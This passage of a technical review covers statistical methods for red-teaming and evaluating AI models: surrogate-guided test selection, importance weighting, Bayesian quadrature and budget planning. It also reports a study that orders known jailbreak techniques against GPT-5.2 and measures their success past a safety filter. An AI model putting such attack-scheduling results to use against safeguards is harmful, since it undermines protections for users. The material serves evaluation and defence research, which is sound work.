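The search relies on more than its 100 tests, because Huang and colleagues first fit the surrogate's prior to earlier models' results. This may be why the search needed only three or four tests to find its first failure, while random selection needed 9 on StrategyQA and 12 on GSM8K. They did not compare it with the much simpler rule of starting with the questions that most earlier models got wrong. On benchmarks that the target model has nearly mastered, such a prior may also lead the search straight to questions with wrong answer keys, because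 every good model will appear to fail them.

For generated questions, the choice of examples strongly affected the failure rate. On StrategyQA, replacing the surrogate's examples with random ones cut the rate from 40% to 22%. The drop on GSM8K was even larger, but some of it may be due to a difference in instructions. The generator was told to copy the reasoning pattern of the surrogate's examples, but not that of the random ones.

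Topic-guided generation beat unguided generation on GSM8K, 31% to 7%, but lost on StrategyQA, 26% to 30%. The StrategyQA result contradicts the paper's claim that its methods beat unguided generation on all five target models, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues say they ran each method ten times, but every failure rate in the table is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which suggests three runs.

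The 30% for unguided generation also looks like an outlier. Huang and colleagues tried four other target models and, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, five other generators. In those nine combinations, the failure rate for unguided generation on StrategyQA never exceeded 21%, and the topic-guided version found 2.7 to 4 times as many failures. On GPT-5, for instance, the rate was 17.2% with topic guidance and 5.1% without. Both rates were usually lower with weaker generators, so the generator's quality matters as well as the surrogate.

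### Are the generated questions valid?

A newly written question has no official answer, so Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the answer key. If the key is wrong, the score can be wrong in either direction. The four coauthors checked this by solving 80 generated questions themselves. Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 of them correctly. The other eight fell into three groups:

| What the target model did | Questions | How the key scored it | Correct score |
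|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer as the key | 5 | pass | failure |
| Gave a different wrong answer | 2 | failure | failure |
| Gave the right answer, with flawed reasoning | 1 | failure | pass |

Correcting the keys would therefore add five failures and remove one. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported failure rates are lower bounds. That holds for this sample, but eight wrong keys are too few to confirm it more generally. The sample also mixed questions from guided and unguided generation, so it doesn't show whether one kind had more errors.

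A bigger problem is that some questions have no right answer. Of the five generated math problems the paper prints as examples of failures, at least three are defective. One divides 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls. Another has a quiz contestant answer 11.25 questions correctly. A third gives a person two different ages. The human check recorded whether Gemini 3 Pro's answer was correct, not whether the question made sense.

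Five examples picked for illustration are weak evidence of how common such defects are. But in guided generation, the generator is prompted to write problems harder than the examples it is given, and it can make a problem harder by making it incoherent. If that happened, part of the jump from 7% to 31% on GSM8K comes from broken questions. The results for questions selected from the benchmark don't have this problem, so they are more reliable.

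### How varied were the failures?

Lee and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how varied the failures were. BLEU, a score from machine translation, here measures how many of a text's words and word pairs also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with all the others and averages the results, so a lower score means more variety. Texts in larger sets overlap more, so Lee and colleagues averaged the score over random groups of 100 failures.

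They also set the diversity limit just below the Self-BLEU of the method they were comparing against. In most of the chatbot comparisons, Bayesian Red Teaming therefore found more failures at about the same level of variety or better. The image experiment shows why this matters. A generator fine-tuned on known failures had a failure rate of 47.9%, far above the 27.6% for selecting from the pool. But its Self-BLEU was 71, compared with 52 for the selected inputs, so many of its failures were repeats. (It also had the advantage of training on the target model's results for the whole pool.)

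Huang and colleagues measured variety in two other ways. Topic entropy measures how evenly the questions are spread over topics:

topic entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ / log T

where pₜ is the share of questions on topic t and T is the number of topics. An even spread scores 100%, while a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% over four topics scores 68%. Embedding diversity is the log determinant described earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall score combines the two:

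overall diversity = ½ × topic entropy + ½ × (embedding diversity / 2)

This formula can't give more than 0.75, although the paper says that a score of 0.90 or more indicates highly distinct failures. The scores of 0.71 to 0.74 for guided generation are therefore close to the maximum. Selecting from the benchmark had a higher failure rate than random selection, but its failures were slightly less varied, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 compared with 0.59.

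Embedding diversity may also explain the outlier on StrategyQA. Unguided generation scored 0.57 there, the lowest value in the experiment, while topic-guided generation scored 1.00. Many of the unguided questions were probably near-copies, and if one version fools the target model, the others may too. However, the measure seems to cover all the questions tested, not just the failures, because Huang and colleagues calculate it on 100 inputs and random testing on GSM8K found far fewer than 100 failures.

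The two studies can't be ranked by variety because Self-BLEU compares wording, while embedding diversity compares meaning. A paraphrase with entirely new words counts as different under Self-BLEU but similar under embedding diversity.

### Robots, vehicles and aircraft

Some newer applications have inputs that are easier for a Gaussian process to handle, such as positions and speeds. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested world models, which predict what will happen if a robot takes a given action. Planning software relies on these predictions, so a bad one can lead the robot to choose the wrong action.

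In the main experiment, a simulated robot pushes a block toward a goal. The pool held 12,016 valid combinations of settings such as starting positions. Each method ran 64 searches of 64 tests each, and each test combined the results of eight simulations. A method's score was the number of its searches that found at least one prediction error above a fixed, severe threshold.

| Method | Searches that found a severe failure |
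|---|---|
| Random | 7 of 64 (10.9%) |
| Gaussian process with upper confidence bound | 26 of 64 (40.6%) |
| BasinLens (the same, plus changes to one setting at a time) | 35 of 64 (54.7%) |

BasinLens's advantage over the plain Gaussian process could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but both clearly beat random testing. The random testing result implies that only about 0.2% of the inputs exceeded the threshold, so this experiment is a better test of finding rare failures than the chatbot and reasoning experiments.

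Shi and colleagues also checked whether the failures were due to chance. In a smaller pool, they used new random seeds to rerun the inputs BasinLens had selected. The average error was 1.31, compared with 1.19 for the default starting position, so the failures were reproducible but not dramatic. In another pool, they tested neighbors of the worst inputs, which differed from them by one step in one setting. These neighbors had an average error of 1.25, about twice the 0.61 for neighbors of middling inputs, so failures do form regions, at least in this pool.

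Random testing did just as well as BasinLens on some easier tasks. In a pool of 431 combinations, a search succeeded if it found any of the worst 5% within 32 tests. Random testing succeeded 83% of the time and BasinLens 80%, though two variants of BasinLens reached 96%. A simple calculation shows that random testing should succeed about 82% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. In four studies of models that predict Atari games, the best method was either random testing or the plain upper confidence bound.

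In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) searched simulated highway scenarios for ones in which a car's motion planner fails. They report needing one to two orders of magnitude fewer simulations than a full grid. But a full grid is a weak baseline, since random testing can also find a first failure long before it has covered every combination. The search could also stop once it had found a failure in every cluster that the grid had revealed, a stopping rule that a tester without the grid couldn't use. The planner was a conventional controller, not a learned model, so the study is better evidence about simulation testing than about AI red teaming.

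In *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), a language model proposes tests and a Gaussian process sometimes replaces them with its own choices. The paper tests an image classifier for colored digits and a vision system that detects nearby aircraft, with 1,440 possible combinations of weather, scenery and other conditions. The method worked best when the failures had a pattern, such as a digit missing from the training data, and less well when they were scattered at random. In small input spaces, replacing the language model's proposals with random choices worked about as well as using the Gaussian process. Giving the language model direct access to the Gaussian process worked worse than either. Martin and colleagues give most of these results as graphs from small experiments, so they are only suggestive.

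Other researchers use the same loop without a Gaussian process. *FATE-VLA* (2026) tests robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. It uses decision trees and random forests to predict which scenes will cause a failure, then ranks scenes by predicted failure and by distance from earlier tests, giving predicted failure more weight as the search goes on. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) tests the same kind of model with an evolutionary approach. Quality-diversity methods keep the best example found in each of many categories, so they build variety into the search instead of adding a penalty for similarity.

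## Can selectively chosen tests still measure how often a model fails?

When a tester selects tests to find failures, the share that fail overstates the target model's failure rate. Suppose 100 prompts in a pool of 10,000 make the model fail, a true failure rate of 1%. A surrogate marks 1,000 prompts as suspicious, including 60 of the 100 that cause failures. The tester makes 300 draws, each with a five-in-six chance of coming from the suspicious group. On average, 250 draws come from that group and produce 15 failures, and the other 50 produce 0.2. About 5.1% of the tests fail, which is about five times the true rate. If the tester ran more tests chosen in the same way, the share would settle near 5.1% rather than 1%.

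### Weighting tests by their chance of selection

If the tester knows the probability q(x) of drawing each prompt x, a weight can correct the bias. The tester multiplies each score by

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the prompt's share of the inputs that the failure rate should describe. If every prompt in the pool counts equally, p(x) is 1/10,000. This method, importance weighting, gives the right answer on average for any q that can reach every failure, because q cancels:

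Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x)

In the example, each suspicious prompt has a 1 in 1,200 chance of selection per draw and a weight of 0.12. Each of the other prompts has a 1 in 54,000 chance and a weight of 5.4. The expected weighted total is 15 × 0.12 + 0.22 × 5.4 ≈ 3 failures. Dividing by the 300 draws gives an estimated failure rate of 1%.

An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. In about 80% of runs, the tester finds no failures outside the suspicious group and gets an estimate of about 0.6%. A single failure from outside the group adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. This search finds five times as many failures as random testing, but it measures the failure rate less precisely, with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points compared with 0.57 for 300 random tests.

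A tester who wants a precise rate should favor the suspicious prompts less strongly. With pass/fail results, the variance is lowest when each prompt's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its failure probability. The tester would then run about 87 suspicious prompts and 213 others, and could expect about six failures and a standard error of 0.48 points. Random testing would need about 420 tests to be as precise. Making the chance of selection proportional to the failure probability itself gives exactly the same variance as random testing.

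Weighting also requires random selection. Most of the acquisition functions described earlier always run the highest-rated prompt, so every other prompt has a selection probability of zero, and weighting can't correct for prompts that had no chance of being selected. The usual solution is to draw prompts at random in proportion to their ratings and mix in a small share of uniformly random draws. A 5% share limits each weight to at most 20, but in a set of 300 tests, one failure with that weight would still raise the estimated failure rate by 6.7 percentage points.

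These weights assume that the same prompt can come up twice. Testers usually avoid repeats, so the pool shrinks and the probabilities change after every test. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a correction for this, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE). Before each test, the pool's total score is the sum of the scores already seen plus an unknown remainder. Dividing the next score by its selection probability gives an unbiased estimate of that remainder, so every test yields its own estimate of the pool's average. LURE combines these estimates so that a test's expected weight doesn't depend on when it took place. For test m of M in a pool of N prompts, the weight is

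v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If tests are selected uniformly at random, every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary average. In the example, the first test would have a weight of 0.15 or 5.27 instead of 0.12 or 5.4. The change is small because 300 tests cover only 3% of the pool.

### Averaging the surrogate's predictions instead

Bayesian quadrature doesn't use weights. It estimates the average score as the average of the surrogate's predictions over the pool:

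estimate = (1/N) Σ μ(x)

variance = (1/N²) Σ Σ k(x, x′)

where μ and k are the posterior mean and covariance, and the double sum covers every pair of prompts. The tests need not be random, so the tester can always run the one that most reduces this variance. No single result can have a weight of 20 either.

But the estimate depends on the surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the tester in the example runs only suspicious prompts and learns correctly that 6% of them fail, while the surrogate models the other 9,000 as unrelated to them. The estimate for the whole pool is then 0.6% if the prior mean is 0, and 5.1% if it is 5%. Testing more of the suspicious prompts would not fix either estimate, and the stated variance would also be wrong if the prior was. An importance-weighted estimate approaches the true rate as tests accumulate, even if the surrogate is poor, provided every prompt keeps a reasonable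 chance of selection.

### Active testing, from images to language models

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) combined LURE with a surrogate that guides the selection, to estimate a trained model's average error when labels for the test data are expensive. They draw each input with a probability proportional to the error the surrogate predicts. If the surrogate predicted every error exactly, a single test would give the exact average. They confirmed this in an experiment that used the true errors, and also showed that the estimate is clearly too high without the weights.

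On image classification, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues selected a standard neural network's tests using its own uncertainty, the estimates were worse than with random testing, because the network was confident about some of its worst mistakes. A random forest, a simpler model that makes different mistakes, worked best in that experiment. This is a reason for red teamers to be wary of using the target model's own confidence to choose tests.

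In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made the method practical for language models. Retraining a large surrogate after every label would take too much computation, so they put a few labeled examples in a language model's prompt and used that model, unchanged, as the surrogate throughout. They used the method to evaluate Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 4B on text classification and multiple-choice questions.

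Across four classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in estimation error was 32%. If this refers to squared error, the measure Berrada and colleagues say they use, random testing would need about 1.5 times as many labels to reach the same error. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target, since both the 7-billion-parameter model and Gemma 3 4B worked well for testing the 70-billion-parameter model.

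The standard version first runs the target model on the whole pool, because it assumes that only the labels are expensive. In red teaming, each run may cost $10, so running the whole pool would defeat the purpose of selecting tests. Berrada and colleagues also tried selecting inputs by the surrogate's own uncertainty, which requires running the target only on the selected inputs, and the method still worked well.

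An alternative to LURE is to average the surrogate's expected errors. With a fixed surrogate, collecting more labels doesn't change this average. In experiments, it did well in one setting but much worse than LURE in the others, which illustrates the risk of relying on the surrogate for the estimate as well as for selecting tests.

Wrong labels caused the clearest failure of active testing. On a set of movie reviews, the 70-billion-parameter surrogate gave poor estimates for a target of the same size. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 reviews with the highest errors and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing the high-error reviews solved the problem.

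### Estimating the error from a single run

A tester has only one run, so they can't repeat the experiment 1,000 times to see how much the estimates vary, as a researcher can. Berrada and colleagues therefore estimate the error with a bootstrap. They draw many new samples of the same size, with replacement, from the run's weighted scores and measure how much the averages vary. They also put an approximate 95% interval around this error estimate. They report in their introduction that the interval contained the true error 88% of the time, but in their detailed results the figure is about 94% for most runs after 100 labels.

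*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee because it ignores how each selection depends on earlier ones. The bootstrap also can't account for a kind of failure that the run never found. In the example with 10,000 prompts, a typical run finds 15 suspicious failures and no others. The bootstrap would then estimate a failure rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.9%, a range that doesn't include the true rate of 1%.

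### ProEval's estimates from 7 to 20 tests

Huang and colleagues used Bayesian quadrature to estimate failure rates on nine benchmarks of 700 to 2,000 items each, running only 1% of the items in each benchmark, or 7 to 20 tests. Five of the benchmarks covered reasoning and knowledge, and four covered safety. In the safety benchmarks, the target model judged content that people had already rated, and a failure was a disagreement with the human label. The safety results therefore don't measure how often a model produces harmful output.

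When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, using a kernel built from other models' scores gave an error of 0.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. The table gives the errors averaged over all nine benchmarks, in percentage points, to show where such gains come from.

| How the failure rate was estimated | Random tests | Actively selected tests |
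|---|---|---|
| Share of tests that failed | 6.7 | not tried |
| Bayesian quadrature, raw text embedding | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Bayesian quadrature, tuned encoder | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Bayesian quadrature, other models' scores | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Most of the gain came from the prior, which uses other models' scores. With randomly chosen tests, it cut the average error from 6.7 to 2.7 points. Active selection cut it further, to 1.5. With the other two kernels, active selection increased the average error. It picks the test that the surrogate predicts will reduce the variance most, so a poor surrogate can lead to poor choices of tests.

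With actively selected tests, the raw embedding did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine benchmarks when the target was Gemini, but on only one for GPT-4o and two for GPT-5. The surrogate's prior may partly explain the difference. Seven of the nine errors for Gemini also appear in another comparison in the paper, where the surrogate had a neutral prior mean. If the main results came from that surrogate, the lack of a useful prior may have hurt more than the embedding did.

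Results for a single target are also noisy, because active Bayesian quadrature always chooses the same tests, so each of its errors comes from one run and could be low by luck. Averaged over all 16 target models on MMLU, the error was 9.3 points with random sampling, 6.9 with a prior based on other models' scores and random tests, and 4.6 with that prior and active selection. Using both therefore halved the error of random sampling, whereas Gemini's result alone suggests a reduction to a tenth. The prior and the selection contributed about equally to the improvement.

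Huang and colleagues also report that their method's estimate often came within one percentage point of the true failure rate after one or two tests, while other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many. But they counted the smallest number of tests at which the error was within a point, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when to stop.

Importance weighting did poorly with only 15 tests. The four versions tested, including two with LURE, had average errors of 7.1 to 8.1 points for Gemini, slightly worse than random sampling. With so few tests, one large weight can change the whole estimate. Accurate prior information is also most useful when there are this few tests.

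### When earlier models mislead

For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the math benchmark, the kernel built from other models' scores had an error of 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Randomly chosen tests with the same kernel did no better, at 32.3 points, so the selection rule didn't cause the error. The surrogate had learned from models that fail on different questions, and 13 tests were too few to correct the pattern it applied to all 1,319 questions.

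To avoid such source models, Huang and colleagues cluster the models by their results on other benchmarks and use only source models from the target's cluster. In one experiment on GSM8K, the worst pair of source models gave up to 100 times the error of the best pair. Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen 3 32B were outliers in a clustering based on another math benchmark. On MMLU, the score kernel did worse than random sampling for only two targets, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

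A new target model has no past results to compare, so Huang and colleagues use the results of all the earlier models. This raised the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 1.5 to 1.9 points, but Gemini behaves much like the other models in the study. The models that most need testing may be those with a new design or new safety training, which are also the most likely to behave differently from earlier models.

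The paper proves that its estimate is unbiased and has a bounded error, but only if the target's scores come from the same Gaussian process as the earlier models' scores. "Unbiased" here means that learning the prior from data adds no error on average. It doesn't mean that the estimate is right for a model like Gemma 3 12B. The bound on the error that comes from learning the prior grows roughly with

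√(M / (N − t − 2))

where M is now the number of test items, N the number of earlier models and t the number of tests. M appears because the proof requires the predictions for all M items to be accurate at once, so each prediction gets only a 1/M share of the allowed chance of error. It also adds up the sizes of the errors, so that errors in opposite directions never cancel out. The bound therefore becomes useful only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of items.

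The bound is only informative with far more earlier models than items. For MMLU, with 1,534 items, 15 tests and 95% confidence, the full formula requires about two million earlier models before the bound falls below 100 percentage points. Huang and colleagues had 16 models in total. They suggest that a developer who saves many versions of a model during training could have more models than items. They also note that the estimates are often accurate even when the bound is loose.

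### Intervals that hold when the surrogate is wrong

Some recent methods use the surrogate's predictions and then correct them with weighted results. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, calculate an estimate from each test as

average prediction for the whole pool + (result − prediction) / (N × q)

where N is again the pool size. They then average these estimates over all the tests. If the predictions are too low by two points on average, the second term adds two points back on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the surrogate is. Better predictions make the corrections smaller and the interval narrower.

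Their surrogate represents each model and question as a short list of numbers, learned from past results, and predicts a correct answer when the two lists match well. They fitted it to 2,200 models from a public leaderboard and tested it on 2,200 newer ones, using two collections with about 21,600 questions in total. With complete past results, its 95% intervals for a model's accuracy were as narrow as random sampling would give with four to five times as many questions. The best competing method at each budget would have needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions to match it. The intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, including for newer models.

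The method helped much less without relevant past results. On a science benchmark that had none, Wu and colleagues transferred what the surrogate had learned from another benchmark, and the gain over random sampling was at most 1.32 times. The budgets were also much larger than ProEval's, from about 240 to 3,000 questions.

The guarantee is only approximate for any finite number of tests, because it relies on the average of many results being close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple interval that doesn't need this approximation. With 1,200 tests, it extended 157 percentage points on each side of the estimate, so it included every possible accuracy from 0 to 100%.

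Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a similar correction to LURE. For every item in the pool, they calculate an approximate score that takes little compute, then subtract a multiple of its deviation from the pool average. With a well-chosen multiple and the same selection probabilities, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its former value, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimates based on the true and approximate scores. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance, but 0.3 would remove only 9%. The researchers also derive intervals for LURE itself that, unlike the bootstrap, become reliable as the number of tests grows.

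In experiments with 500 labels on tabular and image data, the method was usually more accurate than both LURE and random sampling. It was not tested on language models. On the image datasets, LURE alone did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted the errors poorly. For red teaming, the cheap score could be a classifier's rating of the prompt, since running the target on every prompt may cost too much.

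Such corrections help less when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 prompts, suppose the surrogate correctly predicts a 6% chance of failure for suspicious prompts and 0.4% for the others. Even with the best selection probabilities, the method of Wu and colleagues would reduce the variance by only about 30% compared with random testing. When a prompt fails, subtracting a prediction of 0.06 from its score of 1 makes little difference. Larger reductions require a surrogate that can predict with fair confidence which prompts will fail.

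### What a search without failures permits

If a model passes 300 random tests, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, as in Kaur's calculation. This requires only that the tests are drawn at random from the inputs of interest and that the judge doesn't miss failures. If the judge catches only 76% of failures, the limit rises to about 1.3%.

The same calculation doesn't work if a surrogate selected the 300 prompts that passed. Suppose the surrogate always picks the prompt it rates most likely to fail, and all the failures are on a topic it rates as safe. The tester would see 300 passes whether that topic made up 1% of the pool or 50%. Without further assumptions, the tester can conclude only that those 300 prompts passed.

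Passing 300 of the most suspicious prompts is stronger evidence of a low failure rate than passing 300 random ones only if the selection favored failures. With a lift of 5, a failure rate of 0.2% would mean a 1% chance of failure on each selected test, so 300 passes would put the rate below about 0.2%. But a search that finds no failures provides no evidence of its lift. A lift of 5 measured on an older model may not carry over to a new one, especially if the developer has since fixed the failures that the surrogate learned from.

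Random selection with known probabilities does give a limit. Suppose that on every draw, each prompt has at least a fraction τ of the chance it would have under uniform random selection. In the worst case, all the failures are among the prompts with the lowest chance, so 300 passes put the failure rate below about 1%/τ:

| Smallest chance of selection, relative to uniform | Limit on the failure rate after 300 passes |
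|---|---|
| 100% (random testing) | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 18.5% (the example with 10,000 prompts) | 5.4% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 0% (always the highest-rated prompt) | none |

The weighted estimates can be misleading when every test passes. Every weighted score is then zero, so LURE and its bootstrap error are both exactly zero. Reporting "0% ± 0%" would imply far more certainty than 300 passes can support.

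A Gaussian process also gives a failure probability for untested prompts, but that probability depends heavily on the length scale, and 300 identical scores contain little information about which length scale is right.

### Very rare failures

If one input in 100,000 fails, random testing needs about 10 million tests to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. Importance weighting can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose all the failures are in a known region that contains one input in 1,000. Then 1% of the inputs in that region fail, and about 10,000 tests there give the same precision.

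It is hard to know whether the region contains all the failures. If it contains only half, tests inside it will give half the true rate, and the results will look normal. About one input in 200,000 outside the region would then fail, and measuring that rate by random sampling is even harder than the original problem.

Engineers have the same problem with simulations of aircraft. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, found importance sampling too variable when the budget is small and developed an alternative that uses a few hundred simulations. They first choose tests near the predicted boundary between passes and failures, until the estimated failure rate stops changing much. They then draw a large random sample of inputs from the conditions expected in operation. They run the remaining simulations on the inputs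 in this sample whose predicted outcomes are most uncertain. The final estimate uses simulation results for the inputs they tested and the surrogate's predictions for the rest.

The second stage helps because a surrogate can be accurate overall and still misclassify inputs near the threshold, which matters a lot when failures are rare. Booth and Renganathan illustrate this with a two-input function that has four failure regions. After 50 tests, the surrogate followed the function fairly well but still put some inputs on the wrong side of the threshold. On their benchmark problems, the two-stage method did better than both importance sampling and spending the whole budget on the boundary.

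A red teamer could use the same approach with a large sample of real user prompts, running those for which the surrogate's predictions are least certain. But the method never checks the surrogate's confident predictions. With 10 million prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, there are only 100 failures. If the surrogate confidently classifies 50 of them as safe, the estimate will be half the true rate.

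## When is the method worth using, and how should the budget be spent?

A surrogate is worth building when the tests it saves would cost more than the work of building it. A tester who wants k failures at a failure rate of p needs about k/p random tests, and a search with lift L divides that number by L. If each test costs c,

saving = c × (k/p) × (1 − 1/L) − set-up cost

Suppose the tester wants 10 failures, 2% of random tests fail, each test costs $20 and the lift is 2.5. The search then needs 200 tests instead of 500, which saves $6,000 before set-up costs. If set-up takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, the method breaks even when each test costs about $6.70. With chatbot prompts at one cent each, the same search would save $3 before set-up costs.

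The lift is an assumption until the tester measures it. A lift of 2.5 is close to the best in the AIR-Bench experiment, but Broadwater and Broadwater point out that their budgets exclude the large first round of testing.

The savings also depend on the failure rate. At 30%, finding ten failures takes only about 33 random tests, so a lift of 2.5 saves $400. At 0.1%, the same lift would save $120,000, but 50 random tests would contain no failure 95% of the time, and a surrogate can't learn where failures are from 50 identical passes. The possible savings are therefore largest when failures are rare, but a high lift is also hardest to get then, unless graded scores or an earlier model's results show where to look.

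### How the alternatives compare

A Gaussian process has many alternatives. The least familiar may be the investigating agent, a language model that plans its own tests, exchanges messages with the target model and reports the results.

| Method | Results needed first | Uncertainty for an untested input | Handling of text | Writes new inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | none | only for the overall rate | not needed | no |
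| Cheap prompt classifier | none from the target | a score, often badly calibrated | reads it directly | no |
| Nearest neighbors | a few failures | very rough | embedding | no |
| Boosted trees | usually hundreds | a probability, but not how reliable it is | embedding, text features | no |
| Bandit over categories | a few per category | yes, per category | ignores differences within a category | no |
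| Language model that proposes or predicts tests | none | no reliable figure | reads it directly | yes |
| Investigating agent | none | no reliable figure | holds whole conversations | yes |
| Gaussian process | tens, or fewer with a good prior | yes, per input | embedding or named settings | only with a generator |

No published study appears to run all of these on the same prompts, so a tester has to compare them across separate studies. The closest is *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which used 30 known attack techniques and allowed five attempts on each harmful request. It compared three ways of ordering the techniques: by their past success on 50 other requests, by GPT-4o's judgment of what suited the request, and by Thompson sampling, a bandit method that learned from earlier requests. The table gives the share of requests on which GPT-5.2 failed within five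 attempts. The filter is a classifier that screens for unsafe content.

| How the techniques were ordered | With past results | With past results, filter added | Without past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success only (random order if there is none) | 77% | 19% | 19% |
| Language model | 79% | 28% | 55% |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 25% | 64% |
| Language model plus feedback | 80% | 35% | 61% |

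When the past results were relevant, a fixed ranking did almost as well as any other method. Learning during the run helped most when there were no past results or when the filter had made them out of date. With feedback, the language model used about 11,900 tokens per request to order the techniques, 90% of them from a cheaper cache, and reduced the tokens used for attacks by about 1,100. Thompson sampling reduced them by the same amount without using any extra tokens.

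Bandits can work with small budgets. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested a bandit that used information about each scenario, giving it 50 trials from a collection of 824. With failures weighted by their impact, the bandit found 86% of what a perfect search could have found, while random selection found 24%. With 700 trials, the figures were close to 100% and about 82%, so the bandit's advantage shrank from a factor of 3.6 to 1.2. *Red-Bandit* (2025) used a bandit to choose among attack styles, and it beat its rival only when it had enough queries to try the styles. Neither of these experiments, nor the one with GPT-5.2, appears to have included a Gaussian process.

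Direct comparisons with a Gaussian process come mostly from robots and vehicles. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a driving system on scenarios described by 384 numbers, with 170 tests. About 27% of the tests chosen by an earlier Gaussian process method were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random testing and 32% for their own method, which used a neural network. The 384 dimensions are a more likely cause of the Gaussian process's lower rate than the difficulty of scaling, which they blame, because fitting a Gaussian process to 170 results takes almost no computation. On a walking robot with three inputs and 30 tests, the Gaussian process and their own method found similar numbers of failures, though the Gaussian process missed the most severe ones. That comparison had only two runs per method.

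Language models do better at choosing a strategy than at choosing exact points, at least on numerical problems. In *Agentic High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization with Hypothesis- and Evidence-Guided Search*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods based on language models were unreliable with many inputs and 100 evaluations. In their own system, an agent picks a numerical search method and decides how long to run it, and that method picks the points. The system was competitive with the strongest numerical methods on four artificial functions and had the best average result on most of the eight practical tasks. On those tasks, it also had a description of the problem, which the numerical methods couldn't use.

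For text, a language model can replace the surrogate. In *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025), a language model suggests N edits to a prompt and then picks the version it judges most promising. Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that, under certain conditions, this imitates an upper confidence bound whose weight on uncertainty grows like √(ln N). Going from 10 edits to 100 would therefore raise that weight by only about 40%. TextBO beat two other ways of improving prompts, but they did not compare it with a Gaussian process. In the ReElicit experiments on system prompts, the Gaussian process added only a little accuracy.

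Investigating agents are the hardest to compare. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the measured rate of bad behavior depended heavily on which model did the investigating. Agents based on GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 measured very different rates of compliance with harmful requests in the same DeepSeek model. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) also warned that a model may reproduce its own blind spots when it audits another. There seems to be no published comparison of such agents with a Gaussian process under an equal budget. The two could also be combined by having the agent write candidate tests and using the Gaussian process to choose which ones to run.

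On this evidence, a Gaussian process makes most sense for tens to hundreds of tests that cost dollars each and have graded scores. With thousands of cheap results, boosted trees or nearest neighbors are easier and may do as well. If the tests fall into a few dozen natural categories, a bandit is simpler.

### A plan for 300 tests

Suppose a tester has a pool of 10,000 prompts, a judge that gives graded scores, and enough money for 300 tests at $20 each.

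1. Run 50 random tests and fit the surrogate to the scores.
2. Run 200 tests in ten batches of 20. In each batch, the acquisition function chooses 18 prompts and the tester draws the other two at random as a control.
3. Run 50 fresh random tests, which play no part in the search, to measure the failure rate.

How to split the budget between the first batch and the adaptive rounds is a matter of judgment. Parashar and colleagues started with 20 random tests out of 170 in the driving task. *ScreenShot* (2026), a study of drug combinations, used a third of its budget on a first batch and the rest in one or two adaptive rounds. With 300 tests on one dataset, this found about 85% of the best combinations, compared with 76% for random selection. Choosing all the tests in advance, spread across the possible combinations, did no better than random selection, so the gain came from using earlier results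 to choose later tests.

If 2% of the pool fails and the lift is 2.5, the 180 chosen tests should find nine failures and the 120 random tests two or three. That is about 11 failures in total, compared with six for 300 random tests. The lift for the whole plan is therefore 1.9 instead of 2.5, because the random tests needed for checking find fewer failures.

If the last 50 tests all pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 6%. If the tester has kept the same judge, threshold and pool throughout, the other 70 random tests count as well, and 120 passes would lower the limit to about 2.5%. Testers often change these things after seeing early results, which is one reason to keep a fresh sample. It also lets the tester check the surrogate's predictions against results the surrogate has never used.

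*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise recommends choosing some audits at random, so that an organization can follow trends. By its calculation, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure when 25% of cases fail. If 2% failed, the chance would be 29%.

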